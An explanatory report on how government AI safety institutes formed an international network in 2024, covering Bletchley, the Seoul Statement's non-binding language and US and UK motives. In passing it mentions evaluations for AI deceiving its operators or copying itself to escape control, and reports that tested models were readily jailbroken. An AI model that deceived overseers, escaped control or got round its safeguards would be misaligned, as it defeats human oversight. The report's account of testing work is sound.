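# The Founding of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024

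## What were AI safety institutes, and how did they cooperate before the network?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union (EU) issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science (the Seoul Statement), which stated their ambition to build the network. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco that November. The members renamed it in December 2025.

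The network's basic unit is the AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed technical body that researches advanced AI systems, tests them for risks and issues guidance, usually without any power to regulate. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that it is unusual for one public body to do all three jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, told CSIS that the three should reinforce each other. For example, a better way to measure a model's hacking skill improves the tests, and the test results inform the guidance.

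The two oldest institutes had different priorities. The British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists testing first, then basic research, then the exchange of information with other governments, companies and the public. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists standards first, covering safety, security, testing and the authentication of AI-generated content. Neither institute could issue rules, unlike the EU AI Office, which later took the EU's seat in the network. Because the office enforces the EU's AI Act, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, an overview from a European think tank, treats it as the outlier of the group.

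### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the companies that built the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, used this to argue for a public institute. He argued that developers compete to build the best models fastest, so the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

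His second argument was that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what makes building one hard, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. Sunak also used the institute as a reason to hold off on legislation. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and offered testing as the way to understand it.

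After the speech, one expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that the plan offered ways to identify problems but no mechanism to limit the harm, and that companies would still be checking their own work. The founding paper supports much of this criticism. In it, the UK government said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute also depended on companies for access to their models. A government could now learn of a danger before the public did and press a company about it, but the institute itself could not stop a launch.

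### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The British founding paper says evaluations are not pass/fail tests and names four areas for early work: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of a system's safeguards; and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

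Evaluation methods vary with the question. *AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations* (James, 2024) lists methods in the UK institute's guidance, including automated assessments, in which software gives the model a large set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weak points. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In an agent evaluation, they give the model tools and a goal and watch whether it can carry out a chain of steps.

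On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, the UK's AI Safety Institute published results from its tests of five large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. All five were already in public use. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that several models answered more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. In cyber security, several models solved simple challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with those meant for university students. Two completed short agent tasks, such as simple software problems, but failed to plan and carry out longer ones. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.

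These results do not classify the five models as safe or unsafe. Expert chemistry knowledge can help a student or a poisoner, and the chemistry score is worrying mainly when combined with the jailbreak result, because weak safeguards let anyone who asks in the right way get that knowledge. The scores were also soon out of date. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

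The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations May update* reports that the institute used both people and software to grade models' work, and that the two disagreed about what counted as partial success. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between graders, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It was 0.8 among the human graders but only 0.52 between them and the software. The institute has since improved the software. But the disagreement matters for international cooperation, because if graders inside one institute can differ that much on the same work, two institutes can easily publish different results for the same model, and readers would not know whether the model or the grading had changed.

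Courtney Lang of the Atlantic Council (2024), another Washington think tank, observed that experts had not agreed on how to distinguish "frontier", "advanced" and "general purpose" models, or on what red-teaming an AI system involves. Officials call the solution interoperability, which means that methods or rules in different countries fit together well enough for people in one country to understand and use results from another.

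### From a British taskforce to Bletchley Park

The UK institute grew out of a smaller body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce and had Hogarth report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later the taskforce, which was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, reported that its research team had more than 50 years of collective experience (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

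Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that Britain would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute". A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On its first day, 1 November, governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on the opportunities and risks of AI. According to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report, 28 countries backed the declaration, including the United States and China.

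On 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech, the United States announced its own institute. Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the summit, said that the Commerce Department would set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) said that the institute would share information with "the UK's planned AI Safety Institute". Britain launched that institute the next day, with the taskforce's research team as its initial core. The United States did not yet have a team at work.

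On the summit's second day, the UK government issued the document that matters most for the later network, *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, Britain, as chair, summarized what governments and companies had agreed in a closed session. The participants were the EU, ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. China had backed the Declaration the day before but is not listed as a participant. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Statement, which cited the testing statement.

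The participating governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outside testers evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the models would be available. They also planned staff secondments and work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

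Under the statement, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, would test models, while most of the other governments would wait for someone else's results. They could use those results only if there was a channel for sharing them and they trusted the testing method. The statement established neither the channel nor the trust. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding, which fits the statement's wording that governments "recognise" and "plan to". The UK government's press release presented the deal as a move away from leaving safety solely to companies. That fairly describes what the participants accepted in principle, but no company took on a legal duty to hand over a model.

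### The institutes that existed by May 2024

Other governments followed within months, some with new bodies and some by giving the job to an office they already had.

| Body | Date | Position by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Launch on 2 November 2023 | Testing models, with more than 30 technical researchers |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announcement on 1 November 2023 | New, with a director in post since February 2024 |
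| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | New |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | Early 2024 in this role | A research centre dating from June 2022 |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | A regulator with a unit for AI safety |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Plans public in spring 2024 | No institute yet |

Some of these dates are uncertain. CSIS places the EU AI Office in early 2024, and the office's leaders were exchanging briefings with the Americans by April, but the Centre for Future Generations counts its launch from 24 May. The date depends on whether one counts from the legal decision, the first staff or the first director. The institutes were all new, which matters more for understanding their cooperation than the exact dates. By the time of the Seoul summit, only the UK institute had published evaluations of its own that could be compared with another country's work.

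### Agreements between pairs of countries

Governments first tried to cooperate through bilateral partnerships. Britain announced two on the day it launched its institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. One was with the US institute. The other was with Singapore, whose media and technology regulator agreed to build tools with the British for evaluating frontier models. Other governments were more reserved. Germany said it noted the new institute with interest and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

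The most detailed of these agreements is the memorandum of understanding that the United Kingdom and the United States signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, the two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, down to the methods, infrastructure and processes underneath
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
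- work together on technical safety research and explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the whole range of their activities, within national law and their contracts

The joint test is the only item in the list that an outsider could confirm was done. Choosing a publicly accessible model made the test easier, since neither institute had to negotiate with a developer for early access. The limit on sharing creates a harder problem. If a company lets one institute examine an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, the findings may have to stay in that country despite the memorandum, even though they are the ones other governments would most like to have early.

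Both governments also promised to seek similar arrangements with other countries and to work with them on international standards for safety testing. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), the technology secretary described the memorandum as a way to follow through on the Bletchley summit's commitments.

The American agreement with the EU came four days later, in Leuven, Belgium, at a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a standing forum of US and EU ministers. It was much more limited, with no joint test or exchange of staff. Under the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the US institute and the EU AI Office committed to "establishing a Dialogue" to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. Accounts at the time described a broader agreement. Trend, a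 news agency in Azerbaijan, reported that the two offices would work together on tools to evaluate models, and quoted Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, who included methodologies and reading each other's rules in the work. These reports had some basis, since the joint statement links the dialogue to an older transatlantic plan for evaluation tools, but the new commitment was only to hold the dialogue.

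The talks were slow to start. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo remarked in *AI Roadmaps Align Between US AI Safety Institute and EU AI Office* that Kelly had been in her job for six weeks when she travelled to Leuven. The two sides held their first technical session on 11 July, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). This was more than three months after the announcement, and after the Seoul summit.

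CSIS lists two further British partnerships, with Canada and France, and signs of future cooperation between the EU and Japan. In its progress report of 20 May, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described one new agreement with another institute to share expertise for testing and create a way for staff to move between the two.

Each of these pacts was sensible on its own, but the number needed grows quickly as more bodies take part. If every body in a group of *n* signs an agreement with every other, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Six bodies need 15. The ten that launched the network would have needed 45, and an eleventh would have had to negotiate ten more.

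Forty-five agreements is the most they would need, since some pairs have little to share, and nine agreements with a single hub, such as London, would connect all ten on paper. But a hub can only pass on what its partners allow, and the UK–US memorandum shows how easily national law and contracts can restrict sharing. Bilateral agreements also don't produce a common method. The UK could agree on one way of grading a cyber test with the US and another with Singapore, and the two sets of scores would not be comparable.

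CSIS warned that any collaboration takes staff time and possibly money, and that governments had few officials with expertise in AI safety. The UK institute, which was the furthest along, had just over 30 technical researchers, and working on memoranda left its staff less time for testing. CSIS saw a single forum as the way to stop the institutes from duplicating one another's research, though a forum of ten would also take staff time.

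Just before the Seoul summit, the agreements that the British government, the White House and CSIS name covered five of the 45 possible pairs of future network members. Britain was in four of those pairs. The fifth was the United States and the EU, whose dialogue had not yet held its first technical session.

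## What did governments agree to in Seoul in May 2024?

At the AI Seoul Summit, governments began to move from agreements between pairs of countries to a single group. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

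Governments issued three texts over the two days, and 16 technology companies made a separate set of safety commitments.

| Text | Date | Adopted by | Content on safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support for institutes and for "networks" between them |
| Seoul Statement, an annex to the Declaration | 21 May | The same leaders | An ambition to develop one international network |
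| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | Plans to share practices and test data, and to build partnerships |

The Declaration is the broad political text, and its nine paragraphs cover innovation and inclusion as well as safety. In paragraph 4 of the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and similar bodies, "including supervisory bodies". That phrase accommodated the EU, whose AI Office enforces a law. In the same paragraph, they welcomed the Seoul Statement, which they attached to the Declaration. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea also presented the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) under the heading "Annex".

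The signatories of both texts were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They were the governments that had attended the closed session on testing at Bletchley Park. Their leaders adopted the Seoul Statement, which gave it more political standing than a note between institutes would have had. The leaders made the commitments without the staff who would carry them out, some of whom had not yet been hired.

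"The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 17 countries that did not sign the Seoul Statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. China is not listed. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers planned to share evaluation data sets "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also wanted testing methods to take account of different cultures and languages, a point missing from the Seoul Statement. They did not mention a single network. The wider group therefore accepted cooperation between institutes, but only the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement aimed to build the network.

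### The Seoul Statement, paragraph by paragraph

The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is under 500 words long. In paragraph 1, the leaders cite the Bletchley testing session and affirm the importance of working together with "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity is an awkward principle for this group because most of the governments would be relying on someone else's test results.

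In paragraph 2, the leaders commend the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". The wording is broad enough to include countries such as Australia and France, which did not yet have an institute. The leaders describe these bodies as working on the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Read literally, this excludes military AI and models still in development, although the Bletchley participants had discussed testing models both before and after release.

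In paragraph 2.1, the signatories acknowledge that policy needs a body of evidence that is reliable, draws on several disciplines and is "reproducible", meaning that another team can repeat the work and get the same result. Reproducibility matters for sharing evidence because a government has little reason to act on a foreign test that its own scientists cannot repeat. The British institute's trouble getting its human and software graders to agree shows how much work reproducibility would take.

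In paragraph 2.2, the signatories say they intend to promote shared scientific understanding through assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel that grew out of the Bletchley summit. An interim version appeared as the Seoul summit opened. Such assessments would "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", and in line with each signatory's own system of governance, so a government could accept all of the report's findings without changing its laws.

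Paragraph 2.3 introduces the phrase that officials repeated most that day, "complementarity and interoperability". Institutes' methods are complementary if they test different things, for example if one institute specialises in cyber tests while another tests models in several languages. Interoperability would let each institute use the other's scores. The signatories expressed only an intent to take steps toward fostering common understanding, including by "endeavouring to promote" the two qualities, without promising either.

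Paragraph 2.4 is the nearest thing to a work plan. It begins "These steps may include" and lists seven kinds of activity:

- making use of existing initiatives
- strengthening one another's capacity for research, testing and guidance
- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate"
- monitoring harms from AI and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations, data sets and the criteria that go with them, or creating them jointly, "where appropriate"
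- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting appropriate research security

The words "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" qualify the two activities that are riskiest for a government. The confidentiality agreements that limit the UK–US memorandum also limit what governments can share about models. Test questions lose much of their value once they leak, because developers can train models on the answers, and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves. The list includes research security because governments will share such material only with partners they trust to protect it.

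The wording on monitoring incidents has no such qualifier, but the signatories did not define an incident or name anyone to collect the reports. They also did not explain what "shared technical resources" would be. The phrase could cover anything from shared testing software to computing power, which differ enormously in cost.

In paragraph 2.5, the signatories say they "intend to coordinate" in order to set priorities, report progress, make their work more rigorous, and promote the development and adoption of international standards. They set no priorities and did not say when or to whom they would report. The Seoul Statement includes both the American priority, standards, and the British one, testing, without ranking them.

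The Seoul Statement mentions the network only in paragraph 3, where the leaders "articulate our shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It does not name the network or identify the key partners. Signing the statement did not make a country a member, and the text did not bar non-signatories from joining.

The Seoul Statement sets no date for the network's first meeting, no budget, no membership rules and no procedure for making decisions. CSIS's paper on the network notes that the statement also leaves goals and mechanisms undefined. The leaders set no target date for the network's work, although ministers said the next day that they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk ready before the next summit, in France.

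### Why the text creates no legal duty

In the Seoul Statement, the leaders "affirm", "commend", "acknowledge" and "recognise" when giving their opinions. They describe action as an "intention", an "intent" or an "ambition", and list steps that they "may" take. The statement does not contain the words "agree", "shall", "commit" or "will".

Diplomats choose their words deliberately to show whether a text is binding, and by their conventions the Seoul Statement is carefully drafted as non-binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a text that is not meant to bind, and suggests "intend to" as one alternative. A presentation on British practice at the Council of Europe lists treaty terms with their non-binding equivalents and marks "agreement" as a word to avoid. The Australian foreign ministry, DFAT,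 has a similar table.

A text's title alone does not determine whether it is legally binding. Under *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a State Department memorandum, the test is what the parties intended, as reflected in the text's language. There is direct evidence of what one signatory, the EU, intended. On 8 May 2024, before the leaders met, the European Commission asked the Council, where the EU's member governments sit, to endorse its signing the summit's three texts on the EU's behalf. The Commission clarified that all three would be non-binding, according to the Council of the European Union (2024).

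A signatory that built no institute and shared nothing would therefore have broken no legal duty, but it might still have faced consequences. According to State Department guidance, a non-binding text can carry "significant moral or political weight", and a leader who publicly endorses an ambition may find it awkward to drop it six months later. How awkward depends on whether anyone is checking, and the Seoul Statement did not assign anyone to do so.

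### Three accounts of the same day

The British government described the text in much firmer terms. The text expressed an ambition to develop a network, but the government headlined its release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* and wrote that a "new agreement" had "committed nations to work together" on the launch.

The biggest change is to the list in paragraph 2.4. In the Seoul Statement, the steps "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate". In the British release, the network's work "will include" sharing that information, without the words "as appropriate". The release also changes "may" to "will" for incident monitoring and shared resources. A reader who saw only the release would think that eleven governments had promised to exchange findings about AI models, when they had only listed it as something they might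 do.

The press release's use of "agreement" is defensible, because a release is not a treaty and the word has an everyday meaning. International lawyers dispute the word too. The United States asked the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on the development of international law, to stop using "agreement" for texts without legal force, arguing that reserving the word for binding texts helps states tell the two kinds apart. The commission's drafting committee kept it anyway, as its chair, Fife (2026), reported in June 2026 in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The release's change from "may" to "will" is harder to defend, because it altered what the governments had said they would do.

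The American account centred on an announcement by Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. On 21 May, as the summit began, she said that her department and the US institute would "help launch" a global scientific network for AI safety. The US institute intended to convene the world's safety institutes later that year in the San Francisco area, where it had recently opened an office. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* presented the announcement together with a strategic vision for the US institute.

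In its press release, the US Commerce Department called the Seoul Statement a "foundational understanding" on which the network would build. It also presented the network as an extension of the US institute's existing collaborations with the institutes of the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the EU AI Office. The release does not mention Australia, France, Germany or Italy, which had signed the Seoul Statement that same day.

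This was the most practical of the three accounts. It gave the network a host, a rough date and a place to meet. It also described the possible participants as safety institutes and other government-backed scientific offices that worked on AI safety and were committed to international cooperation. However, it was one government's statement of its own plans, and no other government had to accept the invitation.

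Australia was also a signatory, but its government described the day differently again. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) wrote that "several countries" had announced a commitment to engage through a network of institutes, which Australia "will also join". In this account, other governments were setting up the network and Australia would join afterwards.

### Who founded the network, and when

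These differences have carried over into later writing, where the network has at least three founding events.

Some writers date the network to the Seoul Statement. The Atlantic Council wrote that the statement "establishes" an international network of institutes, and GZERO Media's *National safety institutes — assemble!* says the network formed at the May summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024) more carefully reports that the leaders reached a consensus to establish a network. The Korea Economic Institute is closer still to the statement's wording, describing the creation of a network as one of its aims.

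Others credit Raimondo. TIME reported that she had announced the network's creation in May. The US government also credited her in September, when NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) referred to her announcement of the network's launch during the Seoul summit. That release publicised the network's "inaugural convening" in November, six months after her announcement.

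The network launched in November 2024 at a two-day conference in San Francisco, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.

CSIS shifted credit for the network from the Seoul summit's organisers to the host of the next meeting. Just after the summit, it wrote that the Korean and British organisers had "secured a statement of intent" for the institutes to cooperate as a network. In a later paper, it wrote that Raimondo, who hosted the next meeting, had "first launched" the network in Seoul, while calling the Seoul Statement the "founding document". The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the text and the second to the initiative.

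The disagreement is partly about the word "launch", which can mean announcing a plan or starting to carry it out, and partly about credit. The British release traces the idea to Britain's own institute, while the American release presents it as an expansion of the US institute's partnerships. Neither account is false, since Britain had the first institute and helped to obtain the text, and the United States offered to host a meeting.

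The network's launch is better dated to November than to May. In May, governments stated their ambition to create the network and the United States said it would act on it, but the network had no members. If the Seoul Statement had founded the network, its signatories ought to match the ten members that launched it. However, Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the ten, which included Kenya, a non-signatory.

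### Was the text too weak to matter?

The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that the Seoul summit's agreements were not binding. South Korea, the host, had struggled to pass its own AI legislation before the summit, which the Asia Pacific Foundation took as a reminder of how hard it is to turn pledges into action. CSIS supported the network but thought its members still had to work out objectives, deliverables and timelines.

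The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made a deeper criticism in mid-May, before the summit. It argued that Britain's AI Safety Institute could examine models only when companies agreed, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. Based on interviews with evaluators, it added that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. The point about access also applies to the network, because the Seoul Statement gives no institute a right to examine a model. The ten institutes can share what companies show them, but their cooperation does not oblige companies to show them more.

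One argument for a non-binding text is speed. In its submission to the International Law Commission, the United States argued that such texts let governments record a shared understanding or advance cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements". An American president can join one without the approval of Congress. The submission is about non-binding texts in general, but the dates in Seoul fit the argument. The leaders adopted the Seoul Statement less than seven months after the Bletchley summit, and 13 days after the European Commission asked for permission to sign.

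The second part is that governments with very different laws could all sign. This argument is not in the American submission, but the wording of the Seoul Statement supports it. The EU had a regulator, Britain was holding off on legislation, and South Korea had a bill that it could not yet pass. The statement expressed only an intention to align policies "where appropriate". A binding duty would have forced at least some of them to change their domestic policies or stay out.

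CSIS viewed the summit more positively than those who thought it a lesser sequel to Bletchley. It accepted that attendance was down and that the added topics had diluted the focus on safety. But it argued that Bletchley had established the idea of a safety institute and Seoul had brought it to international scale. The number of institutes was growing, and their governments now had a text on working together.

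The critics are right about the document but probably too harsh about its effect. The institutes did meet in November, and ten governments probably could not have negotiated a treaty by then. But the meeting also depended on the United States offering to host it, and the Seoul Statement would have been just as valid without any such offer. A network that starts this way depends on at least one member remaining willing to organise it.

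According to the same American submission, US practice requires a binding agreement, rather than a text of this kind, when cooperation between governments involves dividing up intellectual property rights or taking on obligations to pay costs. Two of the steps in paragraph 2.4, joint evaluations and shared technical resources, could easily raise both issues. Under the Seoul Statement, the institutes could write a test together if each covered its own costs. If they wanted to settle who owned the test, or oblige one another to pay for running it, the United States would have needed a binding agreement.

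## What did the United States and the United Kingdom want from the network?

The United States mainly wanted countries to agree on ways of testing AI before each wrote its own rules, while the United Kingdom mainly wanted to keep the leading position it had claimed since Bletchley. Both governments also hoped to stop scarce experts from duplicating work. Officials stated these aims openly, but analysts inferred others that a government would be less likely to state publicly, such as American influence over European rules.

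Press releases and launch speeches are good evidence of how a government wanted people to see the network, but weaker evidence of why it acted, because governments publicize their most attractive reasons. Readers can check those reasons against how the two governments used their money, staff and invitations.

### Avoiding a patchwork of rules

The US government hoped to use the network to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, NIST's fact sheet for the launch on 20 November 2024.

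Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's director, had explained the idea at more length in a public interview in July, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She predicted that more countries would set up institutes and pass laws on AI, and thought some consensus on what this should look like would be good. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the CSIS paper on the network, was blunter about the commercial stakes. He asked her to imagine a safety score on which the EU might require a 10 and the United States only a 5, because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Companies could manage that difference if both measured the score in the same way, but otherwise every American company would need separate compliance staff, and separate science to support them, for each market. Allen asked whether this was a fair description of the point of the collaboration, and Kelly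 said it was "one of the outcomes that we want to see".

Officials stated the general motive themselves, and one accepted an analyst's version of the commercial motive when he suggested it to her.

Allen's example also shows how little of the problem the network could solve. A common scale makes it cheaper to find out that a model scores 5, but not to get the model to 10 for European customers. The network had no power over anyone's laws, and the first part of the EU's AI Act had already come into force on 1 August 2024. The network therefore could not prevent a "patchwork" of different pass marks, though a group of testing bodies could plausibly help if the patchwork meant ten incompatible ways of measuring the same thing. CSIS focused on this second problem in its paper, warning that having to prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive and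 that such demands can become barriers to trade.

The United States' actions fit this narrower aim. It planned the first meeting as a technical working session, and its own institute issued voluntary guidance. But the worry about regulation extended beyond foreign governments. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo claimed that the US institute's work "avoids the risk of overly burdensome regulation from government", without specifying foreign governments.

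In the same speech, she also argued that a developer should not release an AI system if governments cannot certify it as safe. That is a stricter standard than most regulators had proposed, so it is hard to call her aim simply deregulation. But her institute, which she described as "not a regulator", had no power to enforce the standard. She seems to have wanted companies to do voluntarily what strict rules would require.

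### Writing the rules with allies

On the day of the Seoul Statement, Raimondo gave a more political reason. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, she wanted the "rules of the road" on AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". In September, when she and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the first meeting, she used the phrase again in the Commerce Department's press release. She wanted the rules to be "underpinned by safety, security, and trust", and spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners".

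Her wording changed slightly, from who would write the rules in May to what the rules would rest on in September, when she mentioned security instead of human rights. Two press quotations are too little evidence to read much into that change, but both include the idea of a group of friendly governments. Kelly also described the network as a place for "trusted allies and partners" to discuss technical matters.

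The network could not make rules, but Kelly's comparison with aviation helps explain the phrase "rules of the road." She pointed out that countries across the world have adopted airplane safety requirements that reflect a lot of American leadership and know-how. Her institute issued guidance rather than requirements, but she thought many of the same principles could apply. American scientists would write a good guide to testing, and other institutes would adopt or adapt it. Companies would follow it because their customers expected them to, and a parliament that later drafted an AI law would find it easiest to cite the guide everyone already used. The US government would not have to compel anyone, but it would have to act early. Allen made this point by asking Kelly whether Americans wanted to set the pace or react to others, since somebody was going to do this work.

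In keeping with that aim, all ten initial members were governments on good terms with Washington, and the State Department co-hosted the meeting. But the US government also invited scientists from governments outside the network, which suggests it wanted the methods to reach beyond the group that would develop them.

Blinken's own reason was much vaguer. He called international collaboration on AI safety critical to using AI on "the world's greatest challenges" and called the network "a cornerstone of this effort". Almost anything the United States could have done in San Francisco seems consistent with this.

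### Rivalry with China

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the US Senate, named China, which Raimondo had only alluded to. In recorded remarks for the launch, he said that the United States and its allies must "ensure the Chinese Communist Party does not write the rules of the road", according to GovTech's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration* (2024), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report.

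Schumer was a senator and did not run the network. The officials who did were more careful and did not mention China in the fact sheet. They came closest when they presented a new taskforce for testing national security risks as a way to maintain American leadership and stop "adversaries from misusing American innovation". The taskforce consisted of US agencies and was not part of the network.

In September, Raimondo had sounded open to some contact with China. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* carried an Associated Press report that described China as the biggest AI power missing from the list. The same passage quoted Raimondo as "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She then mentioned "certain risks that we are aligned in wanting to avoid", such as AI applied to nuclear weapons. If she meant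 aligned with China, as the context suggests, she thought the two rivals shared an interest in at least some of the work.

China's absence from the network does not show whether the United States and the United Kingdom wanted to beat China, because a government that only worried about leaks of sensitive test questions would also have left it out.

The wider mood in Washington was competitive. According to TIME, the day before the launch a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. Rivalry with China probably did more than the network's scientific work to make it easy to defend in Congress. This mattered because Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and had repeatedly called staying ahead of China his priority. Todd Young,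 a Republican senator who also sent recorded remarks, called global collaboration "essential", so the network had at least one supporter in Trump's party.

Concern about China continued after the administration changed in January 2025. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a Commerce Department analysis in the spring of 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up some sort of AI safety protocol, and that they could do so only because the United States was ahead.

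### Safety, trust and adoption

Raimondo's favourite argument for the network was economic. TIME quoted her at the launch: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." Kelly had made almost the same argument in July, and at a public event in August she said that driving innovation was "really our north star", according to Washington AI Network (2024).

The argument is a response to people who think safety work slows AI down. Allen drew a comparison with electric cars, saying few people would want one with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. CSIS's paper on the network compared safety work to brakes, which slow a car down but also make people willing to drive fast.

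Each link in the chain is a claim about how people behave, and Raimondo gave no evidence for any of them in her speech. The link from safety to trust looks the weakest, because a test can build trust only if buyers hear about the result and understand it. CSIS suggested the US road safety agency, NHTSA, as a model. NHTSA crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars, and manufacturers advertise the ratings. No AI safety institute issued anything so simple, and the British one had ruled out declaring any system safe.

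Honest testing also reveals flaws. In the week of the launch, the US and UK institutes shared early findings from their joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. Both found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, and noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems. That finding is useful to the developer, but it would hardly reassure a bank deciding whether to adopt the model.

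The argument was also meant to keep companies cooperating. The US institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer let it, so it made sense to tell developers that testing was good for sales. Raimondo said she wanted the institute "to help industry, not hinder it". OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to voluntary tests before release. According to CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to authorise the institute in law. Companies seldom lobby for a body they expect to hurt them, so the letter supports Raimondo's claim that the institute suited industry. It may also mean that industry did not find the institute very demanding.

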